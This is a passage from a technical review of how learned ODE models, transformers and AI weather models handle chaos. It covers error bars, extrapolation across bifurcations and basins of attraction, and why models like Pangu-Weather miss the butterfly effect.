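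They also tested DynaMix, the pretrained forecaster that had reproduced the Lorenz exponent well, on 13 chaotic systems outside its training set. For each system, they adapted it to 2,000 observations with 10% measurement noise. The distance between the model's attractor and the true one is given as a ratio to its value before adaptation, so a ratio above 1 means that adaptation made the attractor less accurate.

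| Training | Spread uses Jacobian | NLL | Relative distance from the true attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core frozen | Yes | 0.276 | 1.00 |
| Open-loop | Yes | 0.555 | 1.30 |
| Open-loop | No | 0.700 | 1.43 |
| Kalman filter (KAFFEE) | Yes | 0.254 | 1.01 |
| Kalman filter | No | 0.255 | 1.00 |

KAFFEE had a better NLL than both open-loop methods on all 13 systems. But the frozen core did about as well as KAFFEE, given the variation between systems, and including the Jacobian barely changed the filter's score. The Jacobian here was approximate, which may have made it less useful. The comparison also doesn't include Lyapunov exponents. It shows that open-loop training distorted the attractor, which is weaker evidence than the complete loss of chaos on Lorenz-96.

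Even with KAFFEE, the linear formula can fail if observations are far apart, because the spread has time to grow between corrections. The computation per step also grows with the cube of the number of hidden variables, although a simplified version needs less. Once observations stop arriving, the filter can no longer correct the model, and the linear formula will eventually predict a spread larger than the attractor. Herz and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by using ensembles of 200 or more forecasts.

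### Error bars for learned ODE models

Herz and colleagues trained recurrent networks and other models that step from one time to the next, so applying their results to learned ODE models is an inference. The mathematics should carry over. A solver also turns a differential equation into a map from one time to the next, and for a short step the rule for the spread becomes

dP/dt = J P + P Jᵀ + Q

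where J is now the Jacobian of the learned f and Q is the rate at which noise adds to the spread. A learned ODE model with this rule would face the same log-determinant penalty if it were trained by likelihood on open-loop forecasts. Whether it would lose its chaos as readily as the recurrent networks is unknown.

The log-determinant can't explain Sampson and Melchior's warning about their own model, because that model trains with squared error and has no error bars. The older latent ODE model of Chen and colleagues may have a related problem, because training draws samples from the encoder's distribution over starting states. If the learned f is chaotic, those samples spread apart and the expected squared error rises. Training could avoid this by narrowing the distribution, but the usual penalty for departing from a standard normal distribution discourages that. Training could also lower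 the error by reducing the stretching in f.

*Uncertainty propagation networks for neural ordinary differential equations* (Jahanshahi and Zhu, 2026) builds the spread rule into a learned ODE model. One network gives f, a second gives Q, which can vary with the state, and a solver calculates the mean and covariance together. *Sparse-to-Field Reconstruction via Stochastic Neural Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2025) applies a similar rule in small steps to the hidden variables of a stochastic model.

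On the Lorenz system, Jahanshahi and Zhu report that their 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an ensemble of 30 learned ODE models. Their intervals are well calibrated on average, but the comparison somewhat favors their method. They explain that the ensemble's spread came only from disagreement between models with different initial weights and left out measurement noise, which their method includes. A fairer comparison would also vary the ensemble's starting state, so that chaos could spread the forecasts apart.

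Forecast length also matters. An early Lorenz test of the method covered 50 steps of 0.01 time units, or about 0.45 Lyapunov times. A small error grows by a factor of only 1.6 on average in that time, so the intervals could be nearly right even if the learned exponent was badly wrong. In the same test, the method had a higher squared error than the ensemble at every forecast length.

High coverage also doesn't rule out noise masking. The second network can raise Q wherever the forecasts are poor, which widens the intervals without correcting f. To find out whether the widening comes from chaos, one would have to set Q to zero and calculate the Lyapunov exponents of the learned f.

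A noise term is also a poor substitute for uncertainty about f because it adds an independent error at each step, while a wrong weight in the network stays wrong for the whole forecast. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and nothing stretches or shrinks it, then after 100 steps independent errors typically add up to 0.1, while errors of the same sign add up to 1. Real errors in f change sign from place to place, so the difference will usually be smaller. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) explicitly carries uncertainty in the weights forward through networks that model the Lorenz system and a 200-variable version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. It notes that the state and the weights become statistically dependent after a single step, so a correct calculation must track them together.

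Mifsut Benet, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues (2026), in *TORNADO*, take a different approach to blind uncertainty. Their model forecasts fields that vary in space and time, such as fluid flows, and learns how much noise to add in each hidden state, so the spread can vary from place to place without the model using the Jacobian of the dynamics. They report better calibration than three other kinds of generative model, with similar accuracy. Their four main measures are the error of the mean forecast, the quality of the predicted distribution, its calibration and the ratio of spread to error. None of these separates spread caused by unstable dynamics from spread caused by added noise, so a model could do well on all four even if its deterministic part were not chaotic.

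## Failure on unseen states, parameters and regimes

A learned ODE model can give accurate forecasts and error bars on its own test data and still fail on a system that behaves differently from its training records. Training fits f only where the records pass, but the network also returns values everywhere else. How much this matters depends on what has changed.

### Four ways to go beyond the training data

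A forecast can run to later times, start from an unfamiliar state, use a new parameter value, or cross a bifurcation. A bifurcation is a parameter value at which a small change switches the system to a different kind of long-run behaviour. The Lorenz system has one at ρ = 24.74, where steady convection becomes unstable.

| Change | Lorenz example | What a learned ODE model does |
|---|---|---|
| Later times | Train to time 100 at ρ = 28, forecast to 120 | Applies a well-constrained f but loses the true trajectory at the horizon |
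| New starting state | Train on the attractor, start far away from it | Applies f where it has no data, and may end on the wrong attractor |
| New parameter value, same regime | Train at ρ = 5 to 10, forecast at 12 | Usually gets the kind of motion right and its size or timing wrong |
| New regime | Train at ρ = 5 to 10, forecast at 28 | May keep settling to a steady state, or may produce some form of chaos |

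A low training error doesn't rule out the last three failures because it measures f only along the training trajectories. Holding back some records for testing doesn't help if they come from the same starting states and parameter values. In forecasts to later times, the problem is that small errors grow, which a test on short windows barely shows.

A model can respond to a new parameter value only if it has some way of receiving it. van Tegelen, van Voorn and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Learning and Extrapolating System Dynamics Across Bifurcations*, give the parameter α to the network as an extra input:

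dz/dt = f(z, α)

A model trained at ρ = 10 without ρ as an input keeps solving the equation for ρ = 10 when ρ changes. A latent ODE model has to infer the parameter from the first few observations, which may be outside the range its encoder was trained on. Sampson and Melchior's 25% parameter shifts did not change the regime, since the populations kept cycling.

### A combustor, one regime at a time

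An early application to a real chaotic system avoided new regimes. Dhadphale, Unni and colleagues (*Neural ODE to model and prognose thermoacoustic instability*, 2021) burned gas in a 1.4-metre combustor and raised the air flow in steps. The pressure fluctuations were weak and chaotic at first, then intermittent, with bursts of regular oscillation between irregular stretches. At high flow they became strong and periodic, a condition that can destroy an engine.

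The team could measure only the pressure and the heat release. They made up for the missing variables by adding delayed copies of both measurements, which gave a state of 17 numbers. They trained separate models at each flow setting, each on about 48 oscillations of data.

From starting states outside the training data, the chaotic forecast followed the measurements for about 3.3 Lyapunov times. A small error grows 27-fold in that time, so this is a respectable result for a turbulent flame. The intermittent pressure forecast held for about eight oscillations, and the periodic one held for the whole test, about twelve oscillations. Dhadphale and colleagues used a separate set of weights for each of these three regimes. They also used changes in the fitted weights as an early sign of instability, but they did not forecast the motion at a flow setting without training data.

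### A second basin of attraction

Some systems have several attractors, each with its own basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to it. According to *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, the Lorenz system has a chaotic attractor and two stable states of steady convection when ρ is between about 24.06 and 24.74. Depending on where it starts, a run with the same parameters can settle into steady convection or stay chaotic forever. If all the training records settle, a model could fit them perfectly and miss the chaos.

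Göring and colleagues proved that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on unseen states. If a system has several basins of attraction and the data come from only some of them, infinitely many smooth choices of f reproduce the long-run behaviour in those basins exactly but have an error above some fixed amount in the others.

An equation with one variable shows why:

dx/dt = x − x³

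Under dx/dt = x − x³, every start above 0 leads to the resting state at 1, and every start below 0 leads to the one at −1. If the equation stays the same above 0 but becomes dx/dt = x − ax³ below it, where a is any positive number, the two pieces join smoothly at 0 and no trajectory crosses it. Every value of a therefore fits all possible data from the upper basin, but the lower resting state moves to −1/√a, which is −0.5 for a = 4 and −10 for a = 0.01. Neither more data from the upper basin nor a different loss would help locate the lower resting state.

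Göring and colleagues tested generalization to unseen states on the Duffing system, an oscillator that can behave like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two dips. Each dip has a basin, the set of starting states from which the ball settles there. They trained three widely used kinds of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced those trajectories but failed in the other basin. The same designs could learn both basins from data that covered both, so the networks were flexible enough to represent the whole system.

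Even starting from a correct model didn't help. In 20 recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins, further training on data from one hardly changed the error in that basin but raised the error in the other about 20-fold. Without data from the second basin, the loss is flat or falls slightly in more directions, and training moves the weights along them.

Small initial weights could also favour calm forecasts wherever the data leave f undetermined. In a test of recurrent networks before training, every network with the small random weights that modellers usually start from had a single resting state, which it reached from any starting state. Larger weights gave more complex behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train. The test did not cover learned ODE models.

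Knowing the form of the equation can remove the problem. SINDy builds f from a list of candidate terms, such as x, x² and x³. If the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one basin is usually enough to find the coefficients, which also determine the dynamics in the other basin. When the list lacked the cubic term of the Duffing system, the fitted equation was at best locally correct.

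A system with a single chaotic attractor is an easier case than one with two resting states. A long enough trajectory visits every part of the attractor, and almost every starting state leads to the same long-run statistics. Göring and colleagues therefore treat learning such an attractor as ordinary generalisation within the data, and point out that current methods can do it even from short trajectories. The training method still has to get the derivative of f roughly right, as the single-step experiments on Lorenz data showed.

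### A parameter shift on the logistic map

The logistic map is a simple population model in which x, a number between 0 and 1, changes at each step according to

x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

For r between 1 and 3, x settles to a single value. At r = 3 it starts to alternate between two values, and at r = 3.449 it starts to cycle through four. The period keeps doubling until about r = 3.57. Above that, the motion is chaotic except in narrow windows of r where it repeats.

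Suppose that a forecaster has records for many values of r between 3 and 3.449, all from after the map has settled into its two-value cycle, and wants a forecast at r = 3.9. If the two values are a and b, then b = ra(1 − a) and a = rb(1 − b). Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by a − b gives

a + b = 1 + 1/r

So the rule x(next) = 1 + 1/r − x fits every record exactly. At r = 3.2, it alternates between 0.513 and 0.799, just as the real map does. At r = 3.9, starting from 0.5, it alternates between 0.5 and 0.756 forever, but the real map is chaotic and goes from 0.5 to 0.975, 0.095, 0.336 and 0.869.

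This rule has zero error on its training data and on any other settled record from the same range of r. Its Lyapunov exponent is also zero, because two starting values always stay the same distance apart. An ensemble of its forecasts would never spread, while in the real map a small error grows roughly tenfold every five steps.

A model that doesn't take r as an input does worse still. If it learns the map perfectly at r = 3.2, it still predicts the same two-value cycle at r = 3.9. Small errors in this cycle shrink to 16% of their size every two steps, so an ensemble would look more and more certain.

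Records that start from random values of x and include the first few steps show the whole curve from x to x(next) for each r, so the model has to extrapolate only in r. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* reports experiments of this kind, with r between 2 and 3, where every trajectory settles to a single value. The training sequences averaged only five or six steps.

The table gives averages over three training runs. The distance is the Wasserstein distance between the model's long-run states and the true ones, for r above 3. The last column covers cases where the real motion repeats.

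| Model | Distance from true distribution | Right period |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial in r and x | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| Plain neural network | 0.023 | 88.9% |
| Transformer | 0.028 | 78.5% |
| Transformer trained with shuffled values of r | 0.19 | 0% |

The polynomial's distance from the real map is no larger than the sampling noise between two sets of runs of that map, and the polynomial can express the true rule exactly. The neural networks lack that advantage, but they also generated period doublings and chaos that were absent from their training data. Shuffling the values of r among the records removed this ability, so the transformer had learned how r changes the map.

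When extrapolating, one trained transformer went through seven period doublings, up to a cycle of 128 steps, but at the wrong values of r. The seventh came too early, at r = 3.510 instead of 3.570, while in the plain network it came too late, at 3.586. Near the onset of chaos, errors of this size are enough to put a model in the wrong regime.

At r = 3.8, partway through training, the transformer's Lyapunov exponent was 0.431, close to the true 0.422. But at r = 3.9, where the real map is chaotic, the fully trained model's confident forecast settled into a three-step cycle, with an exponent of −0.099. The real map does have a three-step cycle over a range of r values, but the model put that range in the wrong place.

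One-step accuracy also didn't show which version of the model was better. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training updates, the squared error of one-step predictions at unseen values of r fell from 0.0011 to 0.00024, but the distance between the model's long-run distribution and the true one rose from 0.030 to 0.087.

The transformer did closely match the Feigenbaum constant. The gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches this constant, about 4.669, and the transformer's factor was 4.6687. However, many maps with a smooth, rounded peak share this constant, so the match does not show that the model had identified the logistic map. In a check using a family of maps with a flatter peak, the transformer learned an ordinary rounded peak and produced only one of the six doublings that the researchers had verified in the real map.

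### Chaos from records that settle

Learned ODE models have also crossed a bifurcation into chaos. Van Tegelen and colleagues trained one on 16 Lorenz trajectories from the non-chaotic range, with two starting states at each of eight values of ρ. When they raised ρ beyond the training range, the model became chaotic at close to the right value. Its trajectories differed from the real ones in detail but had the same general shape. They judged these results from plots of the motion and of the long-run states, which don't show whether nearby trajectories separate at the right rate.

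They also tried the reverse on the Rössler system, training on chaotic motion and then lowering a parameter until the real system follows repeating cycles. The model recovered the cycles and most of the period doublings, though at slightly shifted parameter values, and added a doubling that the real system does not have. On a predator–prey model, they improved extrapolation with a loss term for known physics. This term kept trajectories that start on an axis, where one species is absent, from leaving it.

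These results show that a learned ODE model does not always predict calm motion outside its training regime. *Context-Informed Neural ODEs Unexpectedly Identify Broken Symmetries* gives another example, in which models trained only on symmetric behaviour before a bifurcation could identify the asymmetric behaviour after it.

In one experiment, *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* trained a transformer on records of the Lorenz system with varied ρ and σ, keeping only those that ended in steady convection. The model correctly predicted whether the motion settles at 593 of the 625 parameter pairs on a grid. At ten selected pairs, its largest Lyapunov exponent always had the right sign. At ρ = 45 and σ = 15, for example, the exponent was 1.258, against a true value of 1.256.

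The researchers chose this grid and this model after looking at results over a wider range, so the figures show what the model can achieve rather than how well it would usually do. Over the wider range, the same model recovered only 9 of 358 cases in which the real system follows a two-loop cycle, 3 of 139 with four loops and none of 22 with eight. It was much more reliable at finding the boundary between settling and sustained motion than at recovering the regular regimes beyond it.

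Another experiment shows what made the extrapolation possible. The researchers trained the same transformer on different ranges of ρ and tested it at ρ = 28 and ρ = 32, using four starting states for each value.

| Training range of ρ | Distance from true distribution at ρ = 28 | Runs that keep switching lobes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.34 | 0 of 8 |
| 1 to 13.93 | 1.74 | 0 of 8 |
| 13.93 to 24.06 | 0.20 | 8 of 8 |
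| All three | 0.10 | 8 of 8 |

None of these ranges contains a chaotic attractor. But above ρ = 13.93, a trajectory can wander irregularly between the lobes for a long time before it settles. The training records include this early motion, so the model had examples of temporary motion very like chaos. Training on records that go straight to steady convection was not enough. Each range had only one training run, so another run might have given a different result, but the gap is large.

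Training data described as having "no chaos" may still include irregular motion that later dies out, in which case a model could plausibly extrapolate to sustained chaos. If someone has trimmed each record to its settled state, the model has much less information to extrapolate from.

### Assumptions that make extrapolation work

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) asked why models trained on a family of related systems often fail beyond a bifurcation. In these models, each system has its own number l, learned in training, and every network weight is a fixed part plus l times a variable part. The team forecast at new parameter values by fitting a formula to the learned values of l and extending it beyond the training range. They call this zero-shot prediction because the model receives no data from the new regime.

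Trede and colleagues found that l usually affects too many weights. In the Lorenz system, ρ appears in only one of the nine entries of the Jacobian, but in an ordinary model of this kind all nine can change with l. The training data barely constrain the unnecessary changes, which grow in proportion to l and can eventually create false bifurcations. They therefore added a penalty that pushes most of the l-dependent parts of the weights to zero, and limited how many independent ways the weights could vary.

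Twenty learned ODE models were trained on Lorenz data from the parameter range where the system settles to a steady state, ten with constraints and ten without. Both groups did about equally well within that range, so a test there would not have distinguished them. Beyond it, the unconstrained models typically failed at the transition to chaos, while the constrained ones reproduced the attractor well past that transition.

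A single number l also controls both the position of a steady state and the rate at which nearby trajectories converge or separate, although these can vary separately. When ρ in the Lorenz system rises from 10 to 28, the entry ρ in the Jacobian at the origin grows 2.8-fold. The steady states of convection are at x = ±√(β(ρ − 1)), so their distance from x = 0 grows only 1.7-fold, from 4.9 to 8.5. The remedy is to use two numbers, one for the weights that affect the Jacobian and one for those that only shift f. On the Selkov system, a two-variable oscillator, models with this split learned only from trajectories that settle to a steady state. They predicted both the start of a repeating cycle and its disappearance at a more extreme parameter value.

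One difficulty affects models that step from one time to the next but not learned ODE models. If dx/dt = p · x, the right-hand side is proportional to p, but a step of length h multiplies x by

exp(ph) = 1 + ph + p²h²/2 + …

A stepping model whose weights vary linearly with l misses the p² term, and the resulting error grows quickly outside the training range. A learned ODE model represents dx/dt directly, so it doesn't have this problem.

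The method assumes that the parameter enters the real equations in the form

dx/dt = f₀(x) + p · f₁(x)

or that a simple change of variable, such as treating p² as the parameter, brings them into this form. It also assumes that the parameter affects only a few entries of the Jacobian. The Lorenz equations meet both conditions, as do many textbook models, but Trede and colleagues acknowledge that other systems may not. A forecaster with data from one regime can check how well the assumptions fit there, but not whether they continue to hold in the next.

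### When the real system stops being chaotic

A model can also make the opposite mistake and remain chaotic after the real system has become regular. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, studied a simulated food chain whose populations fluctuate chaotically when K, the amount of the basic resource the environment can support, is at most 0.99976. Above that value, they fluctuate for a while and then the predators die out.

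Transformers trained on chaotic data at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 forecast well for four to five Lyapunov times at those values, but at K = 1 they predicted that the fluctuations would continue and the predators would survive. In 1,000 runs with K raised further, they predicted a collapse in 38%, at an average K of about 1.15. Predicted collapses were very rare for a model of an electrical grid, even over a wide search range, and never occurred for a model of a laser pulse.

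Reservoir computers are recurrent networks with fixed random connections, in which training adjusts only the output weights. They did far better, predicting a collapse in every run on all three systems and estimating the critical K of the food chain at 0.99986.

It is unclear why transformers failed here and succeeded on the logistic map. The logistic-map transformers were trained on about ten million parameter values and on starting states across the whole range, while Zhai and colleagues used three parameter values and trajectories on the attractor. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the reservoir computers also had only three parameter values.

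Zhai and colleagues suggest that the kind of model explains the difference. A reservoir computer has an internal state that evolves by a fixed rule, so changing a parameter can destroy its attractor, as in the real system. Their transformers calculated the next value from a window of up to 512 past values, and may have learned to continue familiar patterns. The logistic-map results partly fit this explanation, because the successful transformers received only the current state and so acted as a simple map. With a window of 255 past values, the share of cases with the right period fell to 24.5%, although this window was also far longer than the training sequences.

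By this reasoning, a learned ODE model should behave more like a reservoir computer, because its state also evolves by a fixed rule. The Lorenz results of van Tegelen and colleagues are consistent with this, but Zhai and colleagues did not include a learned ODE model in their comparison.

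## Weather models that miss the butterfly effect

A learned model can remain chaotic and still let small errors grow far too slowly. The best-studied large case is AI weather forecasting, where several teams have run similar tests on many of the same models. These models are maps rather than ODEs. A neural network takes the state of the atmosphere and returns the state some hours later, and a forecast repeats this step. A solver also turns a learned ODE into such a map, so the findings on training data and error growth probably apply to learned ODEs too. The findings on time steps apply less directly, because training fixes the step of a weather network, while a solver can run a learned ODE in steps of any length.

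### Smaller errors, faster growth

In the Lorenz system, an error of 0.000001 grows at the same average rate as one of 0.001. But the atmosphere has motion on many scales, from single clouds to waves around the whole planet, and the small scales change fastest. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how a tiny error spreads through these scales. It first grows extremely fast in storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations that started nearly identical no longer have matching clouds. Gravity waves and outflow from the clouds then carry the differences to larger scales, where they grow more slowly. After about two weeks, even the largest weather patterns differ.

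Researchers in this field call this the butterfly effect. (In popular use, the name covers any sensitivity to the starting state, including that of the Lorenz system.) It keeps the forecast horizon finite however small the initial error is. If an error of size ε grows at the rate λ(ε), the time it takes to grow from δ to the tolerance a is

T = ∫ dε / (ε · λ(ε)), from δ to a

A constant rate gives the usual logarithmic formula for the horizon. If the rate instead rises as the error shrinks, with λ(ε) = 0.5 · (a/ε)^(1/4) per day, the integral is 8 · [1 − (δ/a)^(1/4)] days. The table compares the two cases.

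| Initial error, as a share of the tolerance | Horizon with a constant rate of 0.5 (days) | Horizon if smaller errors grow faster (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.000001 | 27.6 | 7.7 |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 8.0 |

With these illustrative numbers, reducing the error from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds 13.8 days at the constant rate but only about one day at the rising rate.

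Today's weather forecasts start with errors large enough to grow exponentially from the beginning, at a rate that depends little on their size. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

These studies use difference kinetic energy (DKE) to measure how small differences grow. At each place, the researchers add the variances of the eastward and northward winds across an ensemble, then average the sums over the globe. If three forecasts have eastward winds of 10, 12 and 14 metres per second and northward winds of 0, 1 and 2, the variances are 4 and 1, so the DKE there is 5. (Some teams halve the result.) Because DKE is a squared quantity, wind differences a thousand times smaller give a DKE a million times smaller. DKE measures an ensemble's spread, not its error, because the calculation doesn't include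 the real weather.

### A thousandfold smaller starting error

Selz and Craig (2023) began the debate with *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They tested Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations and a physics-based model. They compared it with ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany. They started both models on 26 June 2021, when strong storms were over North America, and gave the ensemble members slightly different starting states. The differences matched the estimated errors in real forecasts in one set of runs and were a thousand times smaller in another.

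With full-size differences, the two models roughly agreed. After three days, Pangu-Weather's DKE was 1.9 times lower than ICON's, so its wind differences were about 1.4 times smaller. With the tiny differences, Pangu-Weather's DKE grew only 3.1-fold in three days and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Pangu-Weather also put the spread from tiny differences in the wrong places. In ICON, the maps of spread from tiny and large differences had a correlation of only 0.21, because different processes were at work, while in Pangu-Weather the two maps were much more alike, with a correlation of 0.74.

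In 2026, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models and looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, such as fast early growth of small differences, growth in rainy areas and a limit to the forecast horizon. Pangu-Weather and a much larger transformer called Aurora showed none of them. FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast showed faster early growth, but it came from numerical noise. Graphics processors often calculate with reduced precision, which causes rounding errors that were probably larger than the deliberate perturbations. On ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and the spread in GraphCast was about five times smaller. Selz and Craig could not run GenCast on ordinary processors.

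NeuralGCM is the closest of the six to a learned ODE model. It solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network only for processes too small for its grid. It still misses the butterfly effect, perhaps because training adjusts the network so that the whole model fits the same kind of data.

Selz and Craig then varied the starting differences from full size down to a thousandth and measured how long the DKE took to reach a quarter of its final level. In ICON, this time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In the models without noise, it kept rising by the same amount with each reduction. If DKE doubles about once a day, as they report for ordinary forecast errors, making the starting error a thousand times smaller would add roughly 20 days, and doing so again would add another 20. Anyone who used such an ensemble to decide whether to buy better measurements would greatly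 overestimate their benefit.

### Training data without the small scales

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues attribute the slow growth to coarse-graining of the training data, which removes small and fast motion and often whole variables. They trained several kinds of AI model on ERA5 and on output from PlaSim, a simplified global climate model. None of the AI models reproduced the butterfly effect, although PlaSim itself does.

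They stress that these models still capture chaos. Small differences grow exponentially, as in the Lorenz system, but the growth does not speed up as the differences shrink.

The team also trained networks to run the weather backwards. On ERA5, the backward model stayed skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward model. Such long backward forecasts should be practically impossible, because running a system backwards turns contraction into fast error growth, as in the backward step of the adjoint method. The network has probably learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, without most of the fast contraction.

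To control what the data contained, Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to a two-scale version of Lorenz-96, the idealised atmosphere that Herz and colleagues used with a single scale. It has 8 slow variables X, each coupled to 32 fast variables Y. With the usual settings, the equations are

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σ Yᵢ,ⱼ

dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 · Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 · Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ

where the sum runs over the 32 fast variables attached to Xᵢ. The fast variables change about ten times as quickly as the slow ones. All the networks had the same number and size of hidden layers, and all were trained with squared error. Some received only the slow variables and others received all 264, with steps 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the solver's.

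The table gives the finite-time Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables for very small errors, and the typical error in those variables after one step of the network.

| Model | Step length | Exponent | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 1 | 21.9 | – |
| Trained on all variables | 1 | 26.8 | 0.038 |
| Trained on slow variables | 1 | 3.05 | 0.0056 |
| Trained on slow variables | 10 | 2.81 | 0.048 |

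Removing the fast variables cut the exponent about eightfold. One time unit corresponds to about five days of weather, so the Lyapunov time rose from 5.5 hours to 43 hours. Small errors grew quickly in the network trained on all variables at the shortest step, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network in the last row. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the coarse model learns the average effect of the fast variables without their fast-growing errors.

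Faster error growth may not fully explain the worse forecasts. At the same step length, the network trained on all variables already had about seven times the error after one step, when errors had had almost no time to grow. Its task may have been harder, because it had to predict 264 variables instead of 8 with hidden layers of the same size. The drop in the exponent is more convincing because it is far larger than the variation between starting states.

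### Pangu-Weather in one-hour steps

Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally take the longest steps they can and use the shorter ones to fill the gaps, because the short-step networks are less accurate over long forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own.

Tiny differences grew slowly with 24-hour steps, as before, but quickly with 1-hour steps, where smaller differences grew faster. The skilful lead time fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. A forecast counts as skilful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal normal stays above 0.6, measured here on the pressure pattern at the level with about half the atmosphere's mass below it. The team used higher numerical precision and confirmed that runs with identical starts stayed identical,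 which rules out the processor noise that Selz and Craig had found.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim this is the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour network can behave unphysically near the poles, so they left out latitudes beyond 60 degrees. It also generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and its fastest early growth does not always occur where it rains.

Accumulated error is another, simpler possible cause of the loss of skill. Every step adds some error, and the 1-hour network takes 48 steps to reach 2.0 days, while the 24-hour network takes about nine to reach 9.3. In Lorenz-96, shortening the step without restoring the fast variables raised the exponent only from 2.81 to 3.05. ERA5 also lacks most small-scale motion, so shorter steps alone probably would not restore the butterfly effect. Some of the fast growth in Pangu-Weather may therefore be instability in the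 network.

### Missing scales or averaging

Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but for a different reason. The error in each recorded state of the atmosphere is about a thousand times larger than their perturbations. Many true states are therefore compatible with each record, and a network trained on squared or absolute error does best by forecasting something close to the average of their futures, as in the doubling-map example. Two almost identical inputs have almost the same average future, so their forecasts diverge slowly.

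Hassanzadeh and colleagues give three pieces of evidence against averaging as the main cause. Their Lorenz-96 networks all used squared error, yet fast growth appeared when the data were complete. Diffusion models, which generate forecasts by removing random noise, blur very little but also lack the butterfly effect. The PlaSim and Lorenz-96 data contain no measurement errors, so such errors cannot be necessary for the failure.

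The Lorenz-96 result is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that squared error is harmless when the data are complete. Squared error rewards averaging only when the data leave the future uncertain, as they do when the fast variables are missing, so averaging may still matter when the data omit some scales.

Diffusion models are a better test because training does not push them towards an average. But both teams gave every ensemble member the same random numbers, to isolate the effect of the starting perturbation. A diffusion model can represent unpredictable small-scale motion through those numbers, so holding them fixed may have hidden some of the perturbation's growth.

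*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) lets the random numbers vary. It compares 50-member ensembles from GenCast and three models trained with the CRPS (NeuralGCM-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS) to the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In all four AI models, differences between ensemble members spread to larger scales over time, as they should. But the paper reports that the models poorly reproduced the fast early growth at small scales.

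That second finding rests mainly on one model. At scales of about 400 km, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast started with as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum, so there was no fast growth to observe. NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's DKE and did not catch up. Its solver filters out patterns smaller than about 500 km, and part of its training score excluded them, so its design may explain the result. All the forecasts also began on a single date, the one Selz and Craig used.

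Missing scales therefore seem to be the better-supported explanation, and they may slow the growth of errors partly through averaging. Nobody has yet separated the two effects in a weather model.

### A defect or a source of skill

Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider coarse-graining an advantage for predicting large weather patterns some days ahead, but a defect for studying the limits of prediction or simulating the climate over long periods. They point out that many physics-based models also leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and hardly affect the weather. But small-scale motion matters far more, and they suspect that leaving it out could contribute to AI models' poor forecasts of unprecedented extremes.

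Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms operational forecasts, because errors in current initial conditions are too large for it to matter on average. Severe storms over North America may be an exception. Rodwell and colleagues found that even a physics-based ensemble appeared to underestimate the uncertainty in that situation.

This complicates the use of Lyapunov exponents to judge learned ODE models. Suppose a forecaster fits such a model to the eight slow variables of Lorenz-96 and finds an exponent of 3 instead of 22. The model underestimates how fast tiny errors grow, but those in the fast variables soon reach their full size and stop growing. For the larger errors of a practical forecast, the lower rate may be much closer to the truth. The relevant comparison is between error growth in the model and in the real system at the size of actual forecast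 errors.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, go further and question the two-week limit. They used gradient descent to adjust GraphCast's starting state so that its forecast matched the weather that actually followed as closely as possible. They began with a two-day window and lengthened it in stages, which makes it easier to avoid poor local minima. Over 732 starting times in 2020, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set with longer windows, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

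Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should give such a long forecast. They conclude that the lack of fast growth of small-scale errors in AI models is "not necessarily a deficiency". GraphCast is still chaotic, and its errors double about once a day in their tests.

Vonich and Hakim's method requires data from the period being forecast, so it does not produce real forecasts. A chaotic model may also have a trajectory that stays close to the real weather for a long time, as in shadowing, even if no one can find its starting state in advance. And the adjusted states may compensate for GraphCast's faults. When they used these states in Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

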